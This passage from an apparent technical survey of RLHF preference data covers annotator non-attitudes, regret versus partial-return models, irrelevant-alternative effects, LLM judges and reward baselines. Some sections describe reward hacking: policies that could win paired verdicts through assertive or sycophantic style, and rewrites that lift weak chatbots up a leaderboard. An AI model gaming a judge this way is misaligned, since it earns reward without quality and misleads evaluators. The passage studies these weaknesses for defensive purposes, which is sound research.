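Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels reflect no real preference at all, not even one obscured by position effects or noise. They draw on Philip Converse, a political scientist who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy questions changed almost at random between surveys. People gave these answers, which Converse called non-attitudes, because someone had asked. Later psychologists, including Slovic, described a milder case called constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations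 come to mind.

Three kinds of unstable label can look alike in a dataset but need different treatment. The first is a weak preference. Suppose someone prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of the situations where they might compare them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry model handles it well, converting the 75% into a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Better questions might sharpen the preference, but the label is already informative.

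A non-attitude is a label from a rater who has no view, so it contains no information about which response is better. If raters with a view prefer response A to response B 75% of the time, the fitted difference between their scores is about 1.1. If half the labels came from people with no view who chose at random, A would win only 62.5% of the time and the difference would fall to 0.5. Labels like these shrink the differences between scores without reversing them, and collecting more from the same people doesn't help. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding them or giving them less weight.

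Systematic distortion is worse, because the labels follow something the model should not learn, such as surface wording or presentation order. If the wording of the instructions lowered A's share from 75% to 45%, the reward model would rank B above A, and more data would only reinforce that ranking. The remedy is to fix the question or interface, or screen out annotators who misunderstand the task.

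Repeating questions can expose all three, but it won't catch a labeller who consistently uses a different criterion. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give stable answers, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues think personalised reward models would be the wrong response in that case, since a clearer definition of "helpful" might remove the disagreement.

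One study looked for instability in two datasets of 0-to-100 ratings: PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is. It compared pairs of similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By that measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

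In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view. The team had already selected these cases for inconsistency, so it doesn't follow that 57% of all PRISM labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on content. It treats a greeting as giving no basis for a preference, so unstable ratings of greetings are non-attitudes almost by definition. PRISM's participants rated several models' replies side by side, so a greeting may have scored 10 because a friendlier one appeared next to it.

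The PluriHarms test was closer to a framing experiment. It included three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator scored two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. With only three pairs, the percentage depends heavily on which pairs the team picked.

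Ghafouri and colleagues then argue that, because of this inconsistency, treating all annotators alike makes the data too permissive. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering by consistency would favour people with extreme views and remove some who distinguish more degrees of harm. The team acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

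Statisticians already have tools for this, such as a Bradley-Terry model with a separate noise level for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these tools but doubt that one noise parameter is enough, because a coin-flip answer (a non-attitude) and an answer swayed by wording (distortion) need different remedies. That seems right for distortion, which a noise level cannot remove. For non-attitudes the two approaches are similar, since a model that assigns an annotator high noise already gives their labels less weight. Either way, developers need some repeated questions to tell the cases apart. Most preference datasets have none, though repeating a small share of the items would be fairly cheap.

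### Judging behaviour over time

The choice of reference point becomes harder when raters judge a series of actions. A robot or software agent acts many times before it finishes a task, and a rater often sees only a short segment of its behaviour. The rater could judge that segment by the reward the agent earned, by whether its decisions were sound, or by whether it ended in a better position.

Researchers have turned these possibilities into three measures. Let r_t be the reward at step t. V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards under the best possible behaviour, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a first and then behaves as well as possible.

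- Partial return is the sum of rewards in the segment: Σ r_t.
- Regret is the shortfall from the best available decisions: Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].
- Change in expected return is what the segment earned, plus the prospects at its end, minus the prospects at its start: Σ r_t + V*(s_end) − V*(s_start).

Partial return measures a segment against zero, regret measures it against the best decisions, and change in expected return measures it against what the agent could have expected at the start. Each can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, though regret's sign is reversed because lower regret is better.

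A delivery van starts on a straight street. Reaching its destination, four squares to the right, earns 50 points, and every move subtracts 1. One square to the left of the start is a coin that adds 1 point each time the van enters that square. The van's highest possible score is 50 − 4 = 46, which it gets by driving straight to the destination.

In the first segment, the van moves right twice. It earns −2 and can expect 48 more, for a total of 46, so its regret is 0. In the second, it moves left twice and earns −1, because the coin offsets the −1 for the first move. The best route back from there collects the coin again and earns 45, for a total of 44, so its regret is 2. A model based on partial return predicts that people will choose the second segment 73% of the time, while one based on regret predicts that they will choose the first 88% of the time.

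Without chance, the change in expected return is regret with its sign reversed. Adding a tunnel at the start separates the two. Entering it gives a reward of −1, and the van then has an even chance of coming out next to the destination or crashing, which gives −50 and ends the trip. The expected return from entering is −1.5, so entering has a regret of 47.5. In the third segment, the van takes the tunnel, avoids the crash and drives to the destination.

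| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the destination | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour past the coin | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Tunnel, with luck | 48 | 47.5 | +2 |

Each of the three measures ranks the segments in a different order. A rater who praises the lucky van is judging the outcome, while one who condemns it is judging the decision. A training method designed for the wrong kind of judgment will interpret the label incorrectly.

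### Which measure recovers the right goal, and which one people use

Most work on learning from segments has assumed that people judge them by partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) first asked which measure would be most informative if people followed it perfectly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

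They proved that regret has this property. A reward function that fits all the comparisons must rank the segments in the same order as the true reward function. The top-ranked segments have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions. Since every segment appears in the data, these segments show which actions are optimal in every state, and that determines the best policies.

Partial return can fail in several ways. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is the better choice. If the prize were 9, the safe action would be. But a rater who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the comparisons don't reveal which action is right. (If raters made random errors, the error rates would in principle contain that information.)

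The other main failure is a version of the arbitrary zero problem in ordinary reward models. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the total for any three-step segment by 6, so comparisons between two such segments don't change. But in the van example, the reward for a move would rise from -1 to 1, and the best policy would be to drive around forever. Comparing segments by regret avoids this, because the added reward changes which actions are optimal and therefore changes the comparisons.

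The proof for regret assumes unlimited data and raters who can recognise an optimal action. Raters are least likely to recognise one on the difficult tasks where developers most want help.

Knox and colleagues taught participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk the rules of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards much like those above, and then asked them to compare short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out data was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. Regret describes people's preferences better than partial return, but neither describes them very well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved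 the van's position, which partial return cannot explain.

With small training sets, rewards learned under the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under partial return, but with large sets both led to near-optimal driving. The team had collected an extra batch of comparisons solely to help partial return, and without them its policies did worse than random driving. The game involved no chance, so the data cannot distinguish regret from change in expected return.

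This work matters more for agents that take many steps, where raters may see only part of what the agent does, than for ordinary chatbot training. Chatbot training treats a whole answer as one action, which mostly removes the difference between the measures.

### Teaching raters to fit the model

If people don't follow the assumed model, developers can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach on the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). In every experiment, participants first learned the rewards so that everyone would have the same goal.

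In the first experiment, the screen displayed each segment's partial return or its regret, without telling people to use it. This was a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would not need the labels. The second experiment taught people to work out one of the measures, gave them practice with feedback and asked them to apply it, either in the same game or in a new one set in space. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

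The table gives the percentage of preferences that matched the target measure, first in the control group and then in the group the team tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure displayed | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
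| Question changed | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the measure and training people in the same game both moved their preferences towards the intended measure. Training for regret didn't carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since those participants found it harder to concentrate. The control groups were also closer to regret than to partial return, which left less room for improvement. Changing the question had a moderate effect for partial return and none for regret. In another version with random tunnels, a question meant to make people judge by change in expected return ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead moved them significantly towards regret, according to the team's likelihood test.

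These experiments are small. The team removed 19 of 49 participants from the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for failing checks of understanding or attention. In the training experiment, it removed nine of 19 participants from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The significance tests also count individual labels, even though labels from the same person are not independent.

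Closer agreement with the model did not always produce a better reward function. People trained in partial return followed it well in the original game, but the rewards learned from their labels often led to poor driving. This is probably because comparisons of equal-length segments cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, even when raters follow the model perfectly. The results improved when the team added 50 artificial comparisons in which one segment reached the destination early.

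RLHF is meant to find out what people want, so training raters to give the answers an algorithm expects seems to dictate their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave people's underlying reward function alone and change only how people turn it into a choice. A person who wants the van to make money can judge it by what it has earned so far or by its decisions. The algorithm has to assume one or the other, so it helps if the person knows which.

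The reply is convincing about the choice of question. If people construct many judgments on the spot, no wording is neutral, and "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each rater to pick a standard that nobody records. The reply is less convincing about the training, because the final question in the trained groups was no longer about preference. The partial-return group had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which is closer to arithmetic. When asked how often they agreed that the higher score marked the better path, its members averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3 for its own measure. So the partial-return group at least sometimes gave labels that its members thought were wrong.

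The experiment also could not show that training leaves people's values unchanged, because the researchers had assigned the values themselves, in dollars and coins. A labeller judging medical advice or a political argument brings their own values, which researchers can't look up afterwards. A lesson on how to label might tell that person to consider the whole conversation rather than the last reply, which sets the standard of comparison. It could easily also tell them that a cautious answer is always better, which decides the verdict for them. Developers could easily check for this by asking any labeller they train the agreement question.

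## How the other answers in a comparison change the verdict

Raters usually see an answer alongside others, and those other answers can change how good it looks. A scalar reward model scores each answer on its own, which amounts to assuming that the other answers don't affect how people judge it.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Write P(a | S) for the probability that someone picks answer a from a set S. Choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) if the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers is the same in every pair of sets S and T that contain both:

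P(a | S) / P(b | S) = P(a | T) / P(b | T)

A new answer may take choices from a and b, but it has to take them in proportion. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists guarantees this:

P(a | S) = e^(r(a)) / Σ e^(r(c)), summed over every answer c in S

The sum is the same for a and b, so it cancels and leaves the ratio e^(r(a) − r(b)), which doesn't include the other answers.

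*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half the population likes dogs and half likes cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time, so the two guesses have equal rewards. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it has the same reward, and adding it makes the formula predict a share of 1/3 for each guess. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would split between the other two, giving shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" would rise from 1 to 2. Cases like this are common with text because there are many ways to word almost any answer.

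### How the assumption can reward the wrong answer

The same mistake can reverse a reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and raters pick their favourite from two short answers and a long one. The people who like short answers split evenly, so each short answer gets 30% of the choices and the long answer gets 40%. Training looks for rewards that reproduce those shares:

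e^(r(short)) / Σ = 0.3 and e^(r(long)) / Σ = 0.4

Dividing one by the other gives e^(r(long) − r(short)) = 4/3, so the long answer's reward is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If raters had seen one answer of each kind, the short answer's share would have been 60% and the long answer's 40%, and the short answer's reward would have been higher by 0.41. Training amplifies the error. With β at 0.1, a policy that started out producing the short and long answers equally often would end up producing the long one about 18 times as often as the short one.

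Xu and colleagues prove a general version for a population with two tastes. Suppose the starting policy writes the majority's kind of answer a fraction ζ of the time, and each rater picks a favourite from n of its answers. With enough data, the reward model scores the minority's kind higher whenever the majority's share of the population is below

F = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ)

When n = 2, F is 0.5 whatever ζ is, so the kind of answer the majority prefers wins. If ζ is 0.8, F is 0.60 for lists of three and 0.66 for lists of four, so a 60% majority loses once raters see four answers. As the lists get longer, F approaches ζ, so a kind of answer needs a larger share of the supporters than it has of the candidates to win. A starting policy that already writes mostly what people like makes this worse.

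The team also tested it on a small reward model built on Google's PaLM 2, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a brief answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. When each training example contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each example contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%, although the simulated raters still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. This is expected because the three GPT-4 answers split that 70%, leaving each with about 23%, less than the brief answer's 30%.

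This test used one prompt, simulated raters and a deliberately lopsided list. Most preference data come in pairs, which avoid the problem. Rankings also avoid it if developers split them into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did. If 60% of people rank both short answers above the long one, 60% of the pairs that compare a short answer with the long one favour the short answer, so the two short answers don't split the vote. The problem can arise when people pick one favourite from a list, as in Xu and colleagues' example of customer-service agents choosing among several suggested replies.

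Some methods fail even when people compare only two answers at a time. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of people's tastes, uses the logarithm of the policy's own probability for an answer as its reward. If 60% of people prefer one idea to another, training makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. But if the first idea has 10 equivalent wordings and the second has 100, their total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, so the policy expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Long answers can usually be worded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers.

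### The voting condition with the same name

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, has a different condition that is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kenneth Arrow used it in his 1950 impossibility theorem. It requires that a group's decision between a and b depend only on how each member ranks a against b. Arrow's condition is a test for a voting procedure, not a description of how people choose like the condition on choice probabilities. A reward model can satisfy the condition on choice probabilities even when the procedure that trained it fails Arrow's.

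*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours by preference. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If labellers compare only red and blue, blue wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward.

Now suppose they also compare both colours with green, and every pair comes up equally often. Blue still beats red 60% of the time. Blue also beats green 60% of the time, but red beats green every time. No single set of scores can reproduce all three results. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts red 0.31 above blue and green 1.24 below blue, so it predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue when only 40% do. Red's wins against green raise its score, and because each colour has only one score, they also raise red relative to blue.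 The order of the scores matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a colour one point for every rival each person ranks below it. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the reversal in a simulation. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 artificial comparisons drawn from this population. The policy from standard RLHF almost always answered blue when there were two colours, but almost always answered red when green was added.

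Their alternative is a maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability such that no other set of probabilities can beat it on average in head-to-head votes. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. The lottery π satisfies

Σ π(a) M(a, b) π′(b) ≥ 0 for every other lottery π′

Blue beats both rivals by three votes to two, so the lottery always picks blue, whether or not green is available. A policy trained with a method that approximates maximal lotteries almost always picked blue too. When three people's preferences formed a cycle in which each colour beat one rival and lost to the other, the same method produced each colour about a third of the time. Standard RLHF chose green, although the preferences gave no reason to favour it.

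In the first example, red is less clearly the wrong answer than the simulation makes it seem. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last, so a supporter of the Borda count would call red the better compromise. It is harder to defend letting the result depend on which comparisons the developers happened to collect. If labellers had rarely compared anything with green, blue would have kept the higher score.

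### Decoys, compromises and similar options

When "feline" is added as an option, people choose "cat" less often. This is an example of the similarity effect, in which a new option takes choices mainly from options like it. Differences in taste between people are enough to produce this effect, even if each person has a fixed ranking. Psychologists have found other effects that fixed rankings cannot explain.

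Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A shop then adds a third phone at $400 with a rating of 55. It is worse than the $350 phone on both price and quality, but has better quality than the $130 phone. Hardly anyone should buy it, but adding it tends to move buyers towards the $350 phone. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, in 1982. If the shop instead adds a $700 phone with a rating of 80, the compromise effect tends to make people choose the $350 phone more often, because it is now the middle option and looks like a sensible compromise.

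Adding a phone to the list cannot make a person with a fixed ranking switch from the $130 phone to the $350 one. They either keep their choice or buy the new phone. So a longer list cannot make a group of such people choose the $350 phone more often, however varied their rankings. With written answers too, an added option could plausibly change the choice between the existing ones. A labeller who can't decide between a brief answer and a detailed one may lean towards the detailed one after seeing a third that is just as long but contains a mistake.

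### Models that include the rivals

Choice researchers have a general way to represent all three effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the value of option j in a set S as

u_j(S) = v_j(∅) + Σ v_j({k}) + Σ v_j({k, l}) + … + v_j(S without j)

v_j(∅) is the option's intrinsic value. Each v_j({k}) is the change due to one rival k, each v_j({k, l}) is the further change due to a pair of rivals, and so on up to the full set of rivals. The choice probabilities follow from the earlier formula, with u_j(S) in place of the reward. A decoy k makes v_j({k}) positive for the option that beats it, and a similar rival makes it negative. In the compromise effect, v_j({k, l}) is positive for an option that lies between k and l.

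The pet example needs only two such terms. Suppose all three intrinsic values are 0, and "cat" and "feline" each lower the other's value by ln 2, or about 0.69. When all three are offered, the exponentials are 1 for "dog" and 1/2 each for "cat" and "feline", which gives the realistic shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When only "dog" and "cat" are offered, neither penalty applies and each gets half.

The full formula has too many terms to be practical. For ten options it has 4,097 free parameters, compared with nine for a model with one score per option. In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) keep only the effects of single rivals, which leaves 89 parameters. They fitted this model to surveys of how people in the San Francisco area travel to work and to the shops. It fit so much better than the one-score model that they could reject IIA with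 a p-value of about one in ten million.

Zhang and colleagues replace the separate parameters with a neural network that uses each option's features, such as price and travel time, so it can handle options it has never seen. On a London travel dataset, the network's test loss corresponds to a typical probability of 53% for the option people chose, compared with 51% for the best model without context effects and 42% for a simple model with one weighted score per option. On hotel bookings with up to 38 options, the figures were 8.0%, 7.6% and 7.2%, in the same order. Most of the improvement on the travel data came from using the features more flexibly, and accounting for the other options added a little more.

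A developer could estimate how rival answers swayed the raters and remove that influence from the reward, but only with suitable data. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size can never determine even the single-rival effects. With pairs alone, an option that beats another may have a higher intrinsic value or may merely benefit from the contrast, and the data can't distinguish the two. They show that it is enough to have choices from every possible set of each of two sizes, provided at least one size is neither two nor the full list. No developer can collect every set of possible answers, so a reward model would have to generalise from features, and even then it would need some lists of three or four answers alongside the pairs. Separating out an intrinsic value also requires an extra convention, because choices show only how rivals change the gap between options.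 Neither team tested its model on written answers.

### Language models as choosers and judges

Language models now make many of the judgments that human raters used to make. They read the answers together in one prompt, so the verdict on one answer can depend on the others.

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tried the decoy experiment on models of the GPT-3 era, using frying pans, phones, cars and property. The target is the option that beats the decoy. Adding the decoy made Mistral-Instruct choose the target 24 percentage points more often when the target was the expensive option, but 3 points less often when it was the cheap one. Flan-T5 did the opposite, choosing expensive targets 18 points less often and cheap ones 20 points more often. The original GPT-3 chose the target 15 to 17 points less often. Random picking would produce nearly the same drop, because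 the target's chance falls from a half to a third. A third option clearly changed these models' choices, but not reliably in the direction the decoy effect predicts.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran a test closer to reward modelling. They had Llama 3 models rank three answers to a prompt, then replaced one answer and had the models rank them again. The replacement reversed the order of the two unchanged answers in 7% to 17% of cases, more often when the replaced answer came first on the list. In some of these cases, the two answers were probably so close that any change to the prompt would have reversed their order.

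*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, October 2026) separates such noise from real effects more carefully. The study was preregistered, meaning the team fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the results. They made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial classifier that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The texts were banking queries, other customer requests and news stories, all with known correct labels. For each text, the team offered the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option and measured the change in the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the first two options' probabilities), which should be zero under IIA.

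Every kind of added option changed the log-odds by more than the variation between identical calls could account for. On the two customer datasets, the typical shift was 0.20 to 0.23 when the added option was a label from an unrelated subject, even though that label received at most 0.1% of the probability, and 0.43 to 0.52 when it was a paraphrase of the wrong label. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. With 255 options, the typical shift was about 1, enough to move 70% to 46% or 86%.

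The shift was in the direction of the similarity effect. An option resembling the wrong label took probability from that label and moved the log-odds 0.10 towards the correct one, whereas the attraction effect would have moved them the other way. Jev also handled synonyms more sensibly than IIA allows. When the team added the paraphrase, the correct label's probability fell only from 66% to 64%, while under IIA it would have fallen to 49%. But a label that resembles another is not worse than it in every respect, so the experiment did not test true decoys. Rajput and colleagues leave true decoys and the compromise effect to later work. They also tested only one version of one product, and only on classification, which has correct answers, so the shifts may differ in size for judges of open-ended writing.

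### How irrelevant style flips paired verdicts

If a judge's verdict depends on the contrast between two answers, a policy can be optimized to win on that contrast alone. In their main experiments, Tripathi and colleagues measured how easily style can sway a judge when it compares two answers and when it scores each one separately from 1 to 7. The judges were four open models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. For paired verdicts, each judge compared the answers in both orders and could declare a tie.

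The team used three distractors, features that should not affect the verdict. One rewrite made an answer more assertive, one made it wordier, with dense, academic vocabulary, and one made it more sycophantic, with extra politeness and deference. The team instructed the rewriting model to leave facts and figures unchanged and to keep any errors.

In the first experiment, every prompt had a question and three formatting rules, such as a number of paragraphs or a required keyword, that a program could check. The judges were told to consider only whether an answer obeyed those rules. GPT-4 wrote an answer that obeyed all three and then a version with a distractor. Both obeyed the rules, so they deserved the same verdict. The judges nearly always gave the two answers the same score when rating them separately, but rarely declared a tie when comparing them.

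The second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers from six older chatbots. The team recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini add a distractor to the losing answer, and asked the judge again. Averaged over judges and distractors, the losing answer then won in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers side by side, and in about 9% when it scored each one separately.

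| Judge | Flips, paired | Flips, single scores | Ties between equal answers, paired | Ties between equal answers, single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The three distractors worked about equally well, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones. Tone can probably decide the verdict because a judge comparing two equally good answers can only use their differences to choose between them. A judge that scores one answer at a time has no differences between answers to exaggerate.

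A low flip rate doesn't make a judge good, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its verdict. Tripathi and colleagues partly addressed this objection by going back to the formatting prompts and making answers that broke one, two or three of the rules sound more assertive. Paired judges then often preferred these answers to the one that obeyed every rule, especially when they broke only one or two. Judges using single scores picked the better answer about as often as before. So at least when the criterion is clear, single scoring resists the influence of style and still distinguishes better answers from worse ones.

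The MT-Bench result is less secure. It has no correct verdict to check against, and o3-mini was a much stronger writer than most of the chatbots whose answers it edited, so some rewrites may have deserved to win. A neutral rewrite by the same model would have shown how many verdicts flipped because of the editing alone.

The team then tried to manipulate a leaderboard by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. When they recalculated the rankings, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B climbed considerably under paired judging. The rankings from single scores moved less, but they were not very believable even before the manipulation, when they put GPT-4 among the bottom three of six, below at least one much weaker model.

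In all these tests, another model edited the answers on request. Nobody trained a policy on the verdicts, so the experiments show that the weakness exists but not how quickly a policy would learn to exploit it.

### When to compare and when to score

The case for paired judges is that reading both answers together should help a model predict which one people prefer. Wang and colleagues found that human raters often prefer one of two answers they rated the same. Rajput and colleagues provide some evidence that seeing the options together helps models. When they replaced Jev's list of options with a separate yes-or-no question for each, adding options hardly affected the scores any more, but the top-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often. With 128 options, accuracy was 69% for separate questions and 85% for the list.

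That comparison used correct labels, not human preferences, so it supports the case for paired judges only indirectly. Scoring options separately also does not always reduce accuracy. Kev-4B, a different model that scores each option independently, was slightly more accurate than Jev on difficult texts with two options (75% against 73%) and fell behind only on long lists.

Single scores are safer when the criteria are explicit, as with following instructions and getting facts right, and the score will train a policy. Tripathi and colleagues recommend single scoring for both of those criteria. Single scores are also better when developers need to compare scores from different lists, or when many answers are about equally good, since a judge comparing two answers will pick a winner anyway. Paired comparison is more useful when quality is hard to break into criteria, as with a short story, or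 when the aim is to pick the best of a few answers rather than train on the verdict.

Developers can reduce some of the risk of paired comparison. Using pairs instead of longer lists prevents similar answers from splitting the vote, and judging each pair in both orders reduces position effects. The judges in the formatting test could declare a tie but seldom did, so offering that option is not enough. Before training on a paired judge's verdicts, a developer could run the MT-Bench test on it, rewriting the losing answers once in a confident tone and once in a neutral one. If the confident versions win much more often than the neutral ones, a policy can earn reward by sounding confident.

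## Scoring an answer against a reference answer or a group average

A scalar reward model's zero is arbitrary, so a score of 3.0 means little until a developer compares it with a baseline, such as the score of a reference answer to the same prompt or the average score of several answers. Developers make this comparison after scoring, so they don't need to retrain the reward model. Whether the comparison changes what the policy learns depends on how they use the difference.

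### Subtracting a baseline

The simplest choice is to subtract a baseline b(x), which depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The policy that maximises the penalised reward then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^((r(x, y) − b(x))/β) = e^(−b(x)/β) · π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The factor e^(−b(x)/β) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and the best policy does not change.

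A baseline can still make training steadier. The basic update samples an answer and moves the policy's weights by r · ∇log π(y | x), where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. If two answers have rewards of 101 and 99, the update pushes hard towards whichever one the policy happened to write. With a baseline of 100, the rewards become 1 and −1, and the update pushes towards the better answer and away from the worse one. Averaged over many samples, the baseline contributes nothing, because probabilities always add up to 1:

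b(x) · Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b(x) · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = 0

The argument fails if the policy can influence the baseline, for example through its own earlier attempt at the task.

Subtracting b(x) cannot remove an opportunity for reward hacking either. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calls a reward hackable if some change of policy raises its average while lowering the average of the true reward. The subtraction lowers every policy's average reward by the same amount, so any policy change that raised the average before still raises it.

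Shen, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless reported gains from subtraction. Their *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) has the starting model write k answers to each prompt in advance, and subtracts their average score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/k) Σ r(x, y_j)

They argue that subtracting the baseline penalises prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. In their theorem, errors in the reward model shrink the expected difference between an answer and the baseline. But errors also shrink the differences between answers without the subtraction. If a reward model is meant to give 1 to good answers and 0 to bad ones, but misjudges 20% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, good answers average 0.8 and bad ones 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, whatever baseline a developer subtracts from both.

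In comparisons judged by both GPT-4 and humans, the contrastive policy won 32.4% and lost 14.7% against ordinary PPO on harmlessness, and won 36.7% and lost 30.6% on a second safety dataset, with the rest tied. (The helpfulness figures against PPO are identical to the summarisation figures against DPO, so one set may be a copying error.) Since the objective had not changed, the gain presumably came from how training proceeded. One possible reason is that Shen and colleagues also divided rewards by their running standard deviation. If half the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts, removing those differences makes the remaining ones about 1.4 times as large after the division, which could weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

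### The group average in GRPO

The average of a group is now a very common baseline. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes as a standard part of training after the first stage, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

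The group average r̄ can serve as a baseline even though it includes the answer's own reward r_i. In a group of G answers, r_i − r̄ is (G − 1)/G times the gap between r_i and the average reward of the other answers. The policy writes the others independently, so their average satisfies the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer being scored.

Dividing by s is riskier because it discards the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do rewards of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. The differences in the second group may be only noise in the reward model, but they move the policy just as far. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this division and uses r_i − r̄ alone.

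### Transforming the difference

Applying a nonlinear function to the difference between an answer's score and the reference score can change which policy is best. Suppose a policy can answer a request for a wedding toast with a conventional toast or a joke. The conventional toast always scores 2 above the reference. The joke has an even chance of scoring 6 above the reference or the same as it, and the policy can't predict which jokes will work. The joke has the higher average, 3 against 2. If the developer passes each difference through the logistic function σ, the conventional toast gets a reward of 0.88, while the joke gets the average of 0.50 and almost 1.00, or 0.75, so the best policy is now to write the conventional toast.

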